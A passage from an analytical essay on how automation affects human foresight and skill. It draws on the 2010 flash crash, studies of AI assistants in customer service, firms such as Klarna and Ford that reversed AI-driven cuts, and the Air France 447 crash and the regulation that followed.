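Algorithms save most investors a little on every trade, but crash losses fall on the few who happen to be trading at the time. Many of the extreme trades on 6 May came from ordinary customers with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls below a chosen price. The exchanges cancelled the worst trades, but a customer who had sold at 15 percent below the normal price bore the loss. If algorithms save that customer two basis points a trade, the loss cancels out the savings on 750 trades of the same size. Most investors will never take such a loss, so automation can still save them money as a group.

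The trading firms that withdrew did so to protect themselves, and they lost almost nothing by leaving. In the adoption rule's terms, most of the harm from vanishing liquidity is an uncounted loss. Exchanges try to solve this by giving designated market makers advantages in return for staying in the market.

People noticed the crash within minutes, but the joint report explaining it came out nearly five months later. In April 2015, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation, as Encyclopedia.pub recounts. He had tried to mislead other traders about demand just before the crash by placing thousands of E-mini orders that he intended to cancel. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. No exchange returned to human trading because of the crash, and the floor's share of business continued to decline.

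Of the 13 registered US stock exchanges, only the NYSE still has floor traders. An advocate of the floor wrote in Markets Media that the London Stock Exchange's floor lasted two weeks after the exchange went electronic in 1986. Other exchanges may have little reason to hire floor traders, even if the traders are as valuable as their defenders believe. An exchange pays for its own floor, but any improvement in prices helps everyone who trades the stock, including people who trade it elsewhere.

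The NYSE, however, has a source of income that its rivals lack, because it can charge more than twice as much for brokers' late orders as for ordinary auction orders. Hu and Murphy estimate that this brought in an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. They suggest that the late-order privilege may partly subsidise market-making firms that also have brokers on the floor and must keep spreads narrow during the day. If so, investors at the close are paying for a service that benefits investors earlier in the day, and the floor's profits are weak evidence of the value of human judgment.

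The exchange could find out whether clients pay floor brokers for their judgment by letting everyone enter late orders electronically for the same fee. Clients who still paid a broker would be paying for that judgment.

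## Company records and surveys: customer service and quality inspection

Call centres keep records almost as detailed as those of stock exchanges. They usually log when each conversation started and ended, who handled it and what it cost, and customers often rate it afterwards. Customer service also has one of the highest rates of AI adoption, so some firms have already cut staff and publicly said they regret it. Ford has had a similar experience with quality inspection, where losses take longer to appear and are far larger.

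### What an experienced support agent sees coming

Suppose a shop owner can't log in to her payroll software two days before payday and contacts the provider. A novice agent resets her password and closes the chat. An experienced agent also asks whether she has changed her bank details, because he has seen payments fail after such a change and expects that she would otherwise be back on payday with unpaid staff. Experienced agents also learn to recognize customers who are about to demand a supervisor, or about to leave, such as one who politely asks how to export all his records.

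Managers usually judge this work by handling time (the average length of a conversation) and cost per contact. Neither measures what the experienced agent did. In an invented example, agents' time costs 50 cents a minute. One agent takes eight minutes per contact, and 40 percent of her customers have to contact the firm again about the same problem. Another takes ten minutes, and 20 percent of his customers come back. Her contacts cost $4 each and his cost $5. But if customers are equally likely to come back after each contact, her customers need an average of 1.67 contacts to solve a problem and his need 1.25, so a solved problem costs $6.67 with her and $6.25 with him. If her haste also drives away one extra customer in 200, and each is worth $300 in future profit, the firm loses another $1.50 per problem.

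Cost per contact is misleading here because a repeat call counts as a new contact, often under another agent's name, and a customer who leaves doesn't contact the firm at all. Firms can track repeat calls at little cost. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, measures how often customers return with the same problem within three days, a rate of about 38 percent. Foresight about repeat calls is therefore much easier to measure than foresight about air accidents. Lost customers are harder to count because they may leave months later and for many reasons.

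### Learning from an assistant

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes, mostly spent diagnosing the problem. From autumn 2020 the company gave agents an assistant, based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Training sessions for agents were small, so colleagues on the same team got the assistant in different months and the researchers could compare them.

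Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, and agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly, yet they followed more of the suggestions as the months passed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have accepted adequate answers instead of looking for better ones. The researchers also warn that future versions of the assistant could suffer if the best agents contribute fewer original answers, a concern close to Cai's about the shared record.

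When the assistant broke down for minutes or hours, agents still finished chats roughly 15 to 25 percent faster than in the months before adoption. If they had simply become dependent on it, they should have been slower than before. Agents who had used it for only a month did little better than before, while those with three months' use were clearly faster. The improvement was concentrated among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Most studies of AI and productivity measure people only while they have the tool, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) identifies this study as an exception.

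The result contrasts with the Turkish school experiment, where pupils who used an ordinary assistant learned less. One likely reason is that in each chat, support agents see within a minute how the customer reacts to a suggested reply, while pupils who copy an answer get no such feedback. Kahneman and Klein consider quick feedback necessary for skilled intuition.

The outages are good evidence against the simplest account of skill erosion, but they provide little evidence about foresight. The researchers knew how long each chat lasted during an outage, but not whether the agent solved the problem. Agents can finish sooner by asking fewer questions, but the best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that managers often just tell agents to cut their handling time, when better advice would be to ask more questions at the start. Outages were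 also rare, so the estimates are noisy.

The assistant shortened chats most on moderately rare topics, by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent on the most common topics and 11 percent on the rarest. It offered no suggestions when it had too little data. This fits the idea that a machine can pool thousands of people's experience of uncommon cases but can't help with cases that hardly anyone has met.

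Alibaba's repeat-contact figure allows a more direct test. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in early 2024 in which the company gave a similar assistant to about half of 5,940 recently hired agents. Agents with the assistant identified problems 8 percent faster and got slightly higher customer ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem just as often. This may be because the assistant gave agents no new power to issue refunds or make exceptions.

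Among the agents with the highest ratings before the experiment, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and raised repeat contacts by about one percentage point. These agents began to spend more time in other customers' chats and therefore replied more slowly. They were talented beginners, with about four months in the job on average, so the experiment can't show how veterans would respond.

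### When the machine talks to the customer

Later in 2024 Alibaba tested an AI system that dealt with customers directly while a person supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats over 17 days. The company let the AI handle only standard problems, about 6 percent of all chats. Software monitored these chats and called in the supervisor if the AI could not handle the problem or the customer became frustrated. Supervisors could also step in unprompted.

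| What happened in the chat | Share of AI chats | Rating, compared with a human-only chat | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −0.86 points | No detectable change |
| Software flagged a technical limit | 44% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Software flagged frustration | 9% | −0.93 points | Up 6 percentage points |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | −0.52 points | Down 3 percentage points (weak evidence) |

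Supervisors who stepped in before the software raised an alarm were using anticipatory skill. They took over while the customer was still fairly calm, and they did better than those who waited for a warning about frustration. Once a customer was angry, supervisors wrote fewer messages and looked for fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to supervisors' belief that they could no longer save the chat. Pay gave them no added reason to try harder, because Alibaba paid a fixed amount for each of these chats, without the quality bonus it paid on others. But supervisors did try harder after technical failures, where the same pay applied.

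The table probably overstates the harm that the AI did to frustrated customers. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled alone, but they could not match customers on how prone they were to anger, and some of the frustrated customers would have been difficult for anybody. Supervisors may also have stepped into the chats that were easiest to save. Comparing all the chats that the AI was eligible to handle is safer because Alibaba assigned workers at random. In these chats, ratings fell by 0.41 points and repeat contacts did not change detectably.

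The trial also gives some support to having people keep doing ordinary work. Workers who supervised the AI also handled other customers themselves, and those customers rated them slightly higher than before, apparently because the workers switched between chats less. Wang and colleagues warn that full-time supervisors could gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

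Firms have since replaced the models in all these studies, so the results may understate what current systems can do. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five newer AI agents at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, where the authors work. The tests measured how many customers would recommend the service, minus how many would not. On card delivery, card management, credit limits and product questions, the AI came within about one to ten points of expert staff. The gap was larger in debt management, the hardest of the five areas. Foresight may matter most there, since experienced staff can often tell when a customer is agreeing to a repayment plan he won't keep.

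Nubank scores its AI and its staff separately, and the AI passes cases it can't handle to staff, who therefore probably get harder cases. If they do, equal scores would mean the staff were doing better work. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a firm can raise satisfaction by handing difficult customers to staff sooner. Their two main measures, satisfaction and the share of problems solved without a person, don't record whether the customer closed the account six months later.

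*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested models on simulated customers. Stronger models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro handled complaints more consistently than weaker ones when the researchers changed the simulated customer. This is reassuring about reliability, but it doesn't show whether real customers would take their business elsewhere.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Air Canada

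Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made the best-known claim for AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent.

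In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely and on demand so that customers could always reach a person. In November 2025 it said that its AI assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, which suggests that it restored access to people without giving up automation. The Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* instead describes Klarna as having scaled its AI down.

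Outsiders can't tell how much quality fell, because Klarna never published the measure that led it to change its mind. The good figures from 2024 covered a single month, and customers who quietly stopped using Klarna after a bad experience would not have appeared in them.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia corrected itself much faster. In July 2025 it announced 45 customer service job cuts, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. One of those affected, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked there for 25 years and had helped train the bank's chatbot by writing correct answers to questions it couldn't handle. Her union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news feature on employers who regret AI layoffs, reports that the bank then found calls were rising. Both the feature and *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) report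 that the bank was already paying staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. About a month after the announcement, the bank admitted that its assessment was flawed and withdrew the cuts.

Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was accurate, it came to only about nine a day for each of the 45 jobs. That didn't justify the decision unless each call took most of an hour.

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, but in February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Few passengers would pursue a claim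 for such a sum, so customers probably bear most losses of this kind.

Moffatt's conversation predates ChatGPT, and the models Klarna used in early 2024 are long out of date. A current system would be much less likely to misstate a refund policy. None of these cases is good evidence about lost foresight, either. Air Canada's chatbot got an ordinary question wrong, and Commonwealth Bank miscounted its calls.

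### How many firms cut staff, and how many regret it

These stories give an exaggerated impression of how far firms have gone. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 275 customer service leaders by Gartner, which sells research and advice to managers. Only 21 percent said they had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. If the firms were of similar size, that comes to about 3.5 percent of all their agents. Hiring freezes were more common, at 45 percent.

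Firms also moved people instead of dismissing them. In the same survey, 71 percent of leaders were moving agents to other customer service roles and 39 percent to other parts of the business, while only 20 percent used forced reductions. An agent who moves to another department probably stops practising any skill she had at foreseeing customers' problems, but the firm can still ask her to come back.

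Companies are under strong pressure to automate because it cuts costs. Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents* (2026) reports that the car rental company Hertz sends half of its phone interactions to an AI voice system and has cut its cost per call by more than half. It also reports that 40 percent of consumers would pay extra to avoid the bot. Customers can at least notice a clumsy bot, but people who say they would pay more often choose the cheaper service.

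Several surveys suggest that firms regret replacing people, and most come from companies with something to sell.

| Who paid for the survey | What it sells | Whom it asked | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | Help for dismissed workers, paid for by employers | 600 HR staff involved in layoffs | 36% of firms with AI layoffs refilled more than half of the jobs |
| Robert Half | Recruitment | Over 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% of firms that cut jobs for AI later refilled the same or similar ones |
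| Orgvue | Workforce-planning software | Business leaders | 55% of those who made people redundant because of AI admitted wrong decisions |
| Parloa | AI agents for customer service | 1,001 US adults | Over half would give an automated system three minutes at most |

Robert Half earns money when firms hire, and Orgvue sells a way to plan redundancies better, so both benefit if people believe that firms cut jobs too hastily. Parloa's interest is less obvious because its survey seems to count against its own product, which Tangermann (2026) found striking in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*. But 85 percent of Parloa's respondents said they would be likely to accept a system that solved their problem nine times out of ten, and a company that claims to sell such a system has good reason to publicise how much people dislike the others.

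The wording of a survey's questions matters as much as who paid for it. 凤凰网 reports that only 8.4 percent of Careerminds' respondents said the AI-driven restructuring had fully met expectations and that they would do it again in the same way. That figure leaves out managers who were broadly pleased but would change one detail. The jobs Careerminds counts as refilled may also include ordinary turnover. Illingworth presents Robert Half's 32 percent as a share of all US hiring managers, but it applies only to firms that had cut jobs because of AI.

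Gartner's figures are lower. Seven percent of its respondents had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11 percent planned to. If all the firms that rehired had made their cuts because of AI, then a third of the firms that cut staff because of AI had already rehired. That is an upper limit, since some of the cuts may have had other causes, and it is based on about 19 firms. Careerminds' figures imply that about two thirds of firms refilled at least a quarter of the jobs they had cut, though its survey covered all kinds of work, not only customer service.

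The most useful finding here may be the reasons Robert Half collected from firms that rehired. Forty percent said AI could not supply the internal knowledge and context that employees had, and 38 percent said they had underestimated how much human checking it needed. These are managers' impressions after the event, but they are specific.

### Ford's engineers

Ford's case bears more directly on foresight than anything in customer service. In June 2026 the company revealed that it had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years, after automated quality systems fell short. Bloomberg covered the call with reporters on 24 June, and SupplyChainBrain carried the report as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly expected that simply introducing AI and feeding it the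 existing design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted.

Ford hired the 350 engineers over three years, and some came from suppliers and had never worked for Ford. But headlines such as The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) made this sound like a mass dismissal followed by an apology, and Illingworth writes that Ford let its veterans go and put 350 of them back in June. Quartz (2026) reported that many experienced engineers had left before the company could make use of what they knew. If so, Ford lost skill because people left, not because the engineers who stayed got worse.

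Design requirements include only the lessons that somebody wrote down. An engineer who has watched a seal crack after three winters may know that the official limit is too loose, or that the limit matters only next to a hot pipe. This is soft information, like a loan officer's impression of a borrower, and an AI tool that learns from the requirements won't have it.

The veterans now run compulsory weekly reviews to find ways a design could fail before it reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and have reprogrammed the AI tools. Ford kept its automated inspection. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a system of more than 1,000 smartphone cameras in 33 plants that check parts such as hoses and electrical connections and alert the operator to faults. A camera can check whether a connector is properly attached thousands of times a day,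 and someone can verify the result at once. Ford seems to have learned to rely on people to judge whether the connector will work loose after two years on bad roads.

On 25 June, the day after the call, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, up from tenth the year before and its first win in 16 years. The result can't show that the engineers were responsible, or that Ford has recovered its foresight. The study covers only the first three months of ownership, when few of the failures that veterans worry about would have appeared. Ford was also improving its factories at the same time. *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025) describes a plant where a giant scoreboard showed workers daily results for quality, safety and cost. The cameras probably helped too, and Ford's executives credit a "culture change" as well as the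 engineers.

Recalls are a better measure of missed problems, and they have not yet improved much. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States in June 2026. Galhotra was right to call recalls a lagging indicator, because many concern cars designed before the veterans arrived. For the same reason, nobody can yet check his prediction that recalls will fall. Ford could run a better test with its own data by comparing warranty claims, at the same vehicle age, between models that went through the new reviews and models that did not.

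The hiring was probably still a good bet. Rogelberg puts the cost of recalls by mid-2024 at $4.8 billion a year. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, 350 of them cost $70 million, so they need to prevent only about 1.5 percent of recall costs to break even.

### When firms corrected themselves

| Firm | Who bore the loss | What exposed the problem | Time until the firm changed course | What it did |
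|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Callers and the remaining staff | Rising calls and a union's legal challenge | About a month | Withdrew all 45 cuts |
| Klarna | Customers, and Klarna if they left | Management's own view of quality | About 15 months | Recruited some people and kept the AI |
| Air Canada | One passenger, until the ruling | His claim to a tribunal | About 15 months | Paid damages |
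| Ford | Ford and the owners of recalled cars | Warranty and recall costs | Several years | Hired 350 engineers and kept the AI |

Ford's management had acknowledged a serious quality problem by August 2022, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ford Recalls Put Its Turnaround in Jeopardy* (2025), and the hiring seems to have begun about a year later. Ford had a strong reason to act because American law requires carmakers to repair safety defects at their own expense. Its share of the loss, as the adoption rule defines it, was therefore high, though owners bore the inconvenience and the danger. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the recalls came from faults that the automated systems missed and a veteran would have caught.

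Firms seem to have found it easier to go back when they did so quickly. Commonwealth Bank's staff had been out of their jobs for weeks at most, and their skills were intact. Ford needed three years and had to recruit partly from other companies. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, similarly says that a firm rehiring call-centre staff has to recruit and train people and also rebuild lost knowledge. The market research firm Forrester expects many of the restored jobs to go overseas or to pay less, in which case the people hired may lack the experience of those who left.

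These four cases are a biased sample, because each came to light through something hard to ignore, such as a phone queue, a lawsuit or a bill for billions of dollars. A firm whose AI loses a few more customers a year than its old staff did would have nothing to announce and may not notice the loss. Firms may also expand their use of AI without waiting to see whether this happens. Alibaba extended its supervised AI to all workers the day after the trial ended. That was defensible, since chats had become about 3 percent shorter overall with no detectable change in quality, but it was too early to account for what happened to customers later.

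Firms could find out by randomly assigning customers to AI or human service and following them for a year or more. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes most of the design they would need. Its tests randomised customers instead of individual chats, and the same staff took over difficult cases in both groups. A company the size of Hertz could also record which customers rented again. The test would have to start while the company still had enough experienced agents to form the comparison group.

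## Accident reports, court cases and regulators' decisions

Accident investigators can reconstruct a few minutes of one failure second by second, in more detail than company records or surveys allow. Courts hear evidence about who knew of a danger beforehand, and regulators publish their reasons for allowing or refusing a change. These sources can show how a gap in skill led to a particular loss, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens, because investigators seldom study flights that ended well. They can also rarely establish what would have happened if people had done the work without the machine.

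### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, published its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* in 2012.

The aircraft measured its airspeed with pitot probes, tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At about 2:02 am UTC, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed. Within a minute the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

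| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and one speed display drops from about 275 knots to 60 | The copilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | The aircraft starts to climb steeply | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, but neither calls for the procedure |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | The other copilot has asked several times for a descent |
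| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The copilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 2:11:42 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the warning stops | The captain returns |
| After 2:12 | The warning comes back when the nose drops | Nobody identifies the stall |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The original fault made the left display wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. When the BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds without the pilot's control movements, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. Accident reports rarely include such a good counterfactual, and this one counts against the pilots, because doing almost nothing for that minute would have been safer than what the copilot did.

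The aircraft's design made a correct diagnosis harder. Several computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the crew received no message about it. The flight director display disappeared and then returned with instructions to raise the nose. The stall warning switched off by design when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so once the aircraft was deep in the stall, lowering the nose set the warning off again and raising it made the warning stop.

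The copilots had shown ordinary foresight before the autopilot disconnected. They had discussed why they couldn't climb above the cloud, and one had told the cabin crew to expect turbulence within two minutes. The BEA found no good reason to criticise how the crew had managed the route up to then. But the copilots did not foresee that a steep climb at that height would use up the aircraft's speed in less than a minute. In Endsley's terms this was a failure of projection, and the investigators attributed it partly to a weak grasp of the physics of flight at high altitude.

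### Skill that pilots never acquired

Automation is a plausible cause of that weakness, but the evidence suggests that the copilots more likely never had the skill than lost it. Neither had been trained at high altitude to fly by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised stalls in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. They could not have learned on the job either, because airline crews do not fly by hand in cruise. The copilot at the controls had joined Air France's training scheme in 2003 and gone straight to the highly automated A320. He fits Bainbridge's description of operators who take over from manual operators but never acquire their skill.

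The captain did not recognise the stall either, although he had nearly 11,000 hours and had begun his airline career on the Caravelle, a jet from the 1950s. But he returned to the cockpit more than 90 seconds into the emergency, with alarms sounding and two colleagues who could not explain what had happened, so his failure is weak evidence of what he would have done had he been in his seat from the start.

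Other crews had coped with the same fault. In all 13 earlier cases of false airspeed readings in cruise that the BEA studied on A330s and similar A340s, the aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Most of the crews in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues lowered the nose at the first stall warning. So Air France 447 is weak evidence that pilots in general could no longer handle false airspeed readings.

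The investigators also found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews had not recognised the problem. Nobody acted on this warning. In another case, in 2003, both pilots of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled the nose up after their probes iced over, much as the Air France copilot later did. When the stall warnings sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and the flight survived.

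Airbus, Air France and the regulators shared a great deal of information about the icing and concentrated on finding better probes. They considered the remaining risk acceptable because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. Because the flights had ended safely, nobody asked whether crews were using the procedure, so a weakness went unrecorded, just as successful human judgment does.

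An internal Air France safety review after earlier accidents and incidents had found that long-haul pilots, and those the airline had trained from scratch, sometimes flew poorly. Government inspectors were unlikely to discover this because they carried out about 80 inspections a year at an airline with 350,000 flights, and crews generally knew what an inspector wanted to see.

The airline fitted new probes to its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off, and finished the fleet by 11 June. That summer it gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session, which included flying at high altitude with degraded controls and approaching a stall. The BEA later recommended regular compulsory practice in recovering from high-altitude stalls, and training that surprises pilots. It did not recommend that airlines use autopilots less, and no airline reversed its decision to automate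 the cruise.

### Two verdicts on the same facts

The criminal case depended on whether the companies' mistakes had caused the deaths. Prosecutors accused Air France of failing to train its pilots for iced probes, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines about the fault. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

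Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it went to trial, and in 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus. The court found that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

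The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That is hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which the aircraft stayed fairly level without the copilot's inputs, unless one treats his reaction as a predictable result of his training. The investigators' findings partly support that view, since they thought other crews might also fail to react to the first stall warnings. But 13 crews with similar training had not lost control. Both companies are appealing, and Airbus (2026) has said it will ask the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, to review the legal questions.

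The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter. Together the fines come to just under €2,000 for each person who died. French officials who appraise transport projects value a life saved at roughly €3 million, which would put the loss at about €680 million, or about 1,500 times the fines. A company that discounts future payments at 10 percent a year would have valued a €225,000 fine due 17 years later at about €45,000.

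The fine also does not rise with the number of deaths. In September 2026 a Paris court again imposed a fine of €225,000, this time on the Spanish airline Swiftair over the 2014 crash of a flight it operated for Air Algérie. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) puts the deaths at 116, about half as many as in the Air France crash. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) confirms that this fine was also the maximum. The Swiftair accident also involved automation and ice. French investigators found that ice on engine sensors led the automatic throttle to hold back power while the autopilot kept the aircraft level, and the crew did not react as the speed fell.

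These sums are only the criminal fines, and civil compensation is separate. Under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, airlines owe damages to the families of passengers who die on international flights. They can avoid paying only the part above a set amount, and only by proving they were not at fault. Insurers usually pay most of this, and the cost reaches the airline through its premiums. An airline can also lose customers after a crash, and AFP expected the verdict to hurt both companies' reputations. The fines therefore do not show that the uncounted loss was large, only that no one can rely on French criminal fines to make airlines invest in pilots' skill.

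### What regulators ask of airlines on manual flying

Regulators have made some flying practice compulsory. In February 2009, less than four months before the Air France crash, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on approach to Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. Its captain also pulled back on the controls when the stall warning activated. Congress passed a safety law the next year, and in 2013 the FAA issued a rule on simulator training that airlines had to meet by March 2019. Pilots must now practise full stalls, recovery from extreme attitudes, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and hand-flying in slow flight, departures and arrivals.

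Regulators mostly recommend hand flying on ordinary flights rather than require it. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a similar bulletin that year. A 2022 FAA circular on flight path management again recommended that airlines give pilots chances to fly by hand. Airlines may decide how far to follow this advice, and some have reason to be cautious, since a pilot flying by hand has less attention for other traffic and uses more fuel if he flies imprecisely.

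In the 2016 audit that cited the 90 percent estimate of automation use, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots fly by hand and had no adequate process for assessing whether they could monitor automation. A regulator with these gaps can check that an airline has held its training sessions, but not whether its pilots would keep thinking ahead after three hours of uneventful cruise.

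Simulator sessions are probably a good remedy for rare emergencies, because pilots should not practise stalls with passengers on board. They are a weaker remedy for lost precision, since precision in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study depended mainly on recent practice. The three pilots of flight 447 had made one, two and three landings in the previous 30 days, about as many as the long-haul pilots in that study.

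### Airline accident rates as automation spread

Accident statistics are the strongest evidence against the view that automating the cockpit was a mistake. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague calculated in 2024 that the risk of passengers worldwide dying in an accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This roughly 39-fold drop came as autopilots and flight management computers took over most of the flying.

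Official figures over shorter periods show the same trend, with some noise. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, counted 2.8 accidents per million departures in 2013 and 1.87 in 2023. The rate rose to 2.56 in 2024, when 296 people died, compared with 72 the year before. In the United States, no passenger airline had another accident as deadly as the Buffalo crash until January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

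Automation is not the only reason for this improvement. Engines also became more reliable, aircraft acquired systems that warn of high ground and other traffic, and investigators fixed the causes of one accident after another. Some of those warning systems are automation too, so its share is hard to separate.

The safety record limits how much net harm lost skill could have done, but it is little help in estimating the actual amount. Suppose fading skill has doubled the risk of dying on a flight. Without that loss, the risk today would be one in 27 million instead of one in 13.7 million, and flying would have become much safer in either case. An airline or regulator that looked only at the trend would see nothing wrong, even though half of all deaths would be avoidable. Automating the cockpit could have been a very good decision even if airlines then spent too little on keeping pilots in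 practice.

### One pilot awake in the cruise

EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires two pilots on all commercial passenger jets and on any other commercial passenger aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. It recently had to decide whether to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Aircraft manufacturers proposed this to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which now often carry a third or fourth so that they can rest in turn.

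*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results of a study commissioned by EASA. The researchers interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They then asked, for each task of a two-pilot crew, what would take the second pilot's place. Their benchmark was that the new arrangement should be as safe as the present one.

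Pilots already take short naps in the cockpit, but for no more than 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours. The main difficulties were these:

- **Illness and drowsiness.** In a simulator study from 1971, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that could match a human colleague. In their own experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
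- **Waking up.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. A fixed recovery period would be hard to enforce, because pilots in the experiments found it unrealistic to stand aside during an emergency, above all if the one waking was the captain.
- **Checking.** A lone pilot has nobody to catch his mistakes. One participant dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only when the second pilot came back.
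- **Bodily needs.** The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in, yet healthy pilots go to the toilet every two hours or so on average.

Under the proposal, a lone pilot would also need more foresight than pilots need today. If a colleague needs up to 35 minutes to become fully useful, the pilot flying has to recognise half an hour in advance that he will need help. In the experiment with the sick passenger, pilots who expected their workload to rise and woke their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited. Alibaba's supervisors likewise did better when they stepped into a chat before the customer lost patience.

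Some of the study's results were more favourable to the idea. Solo pilots rated their workload as comfortable in ordinary cruise, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. But the second pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part. The manufacturers had also not disclosed details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot.

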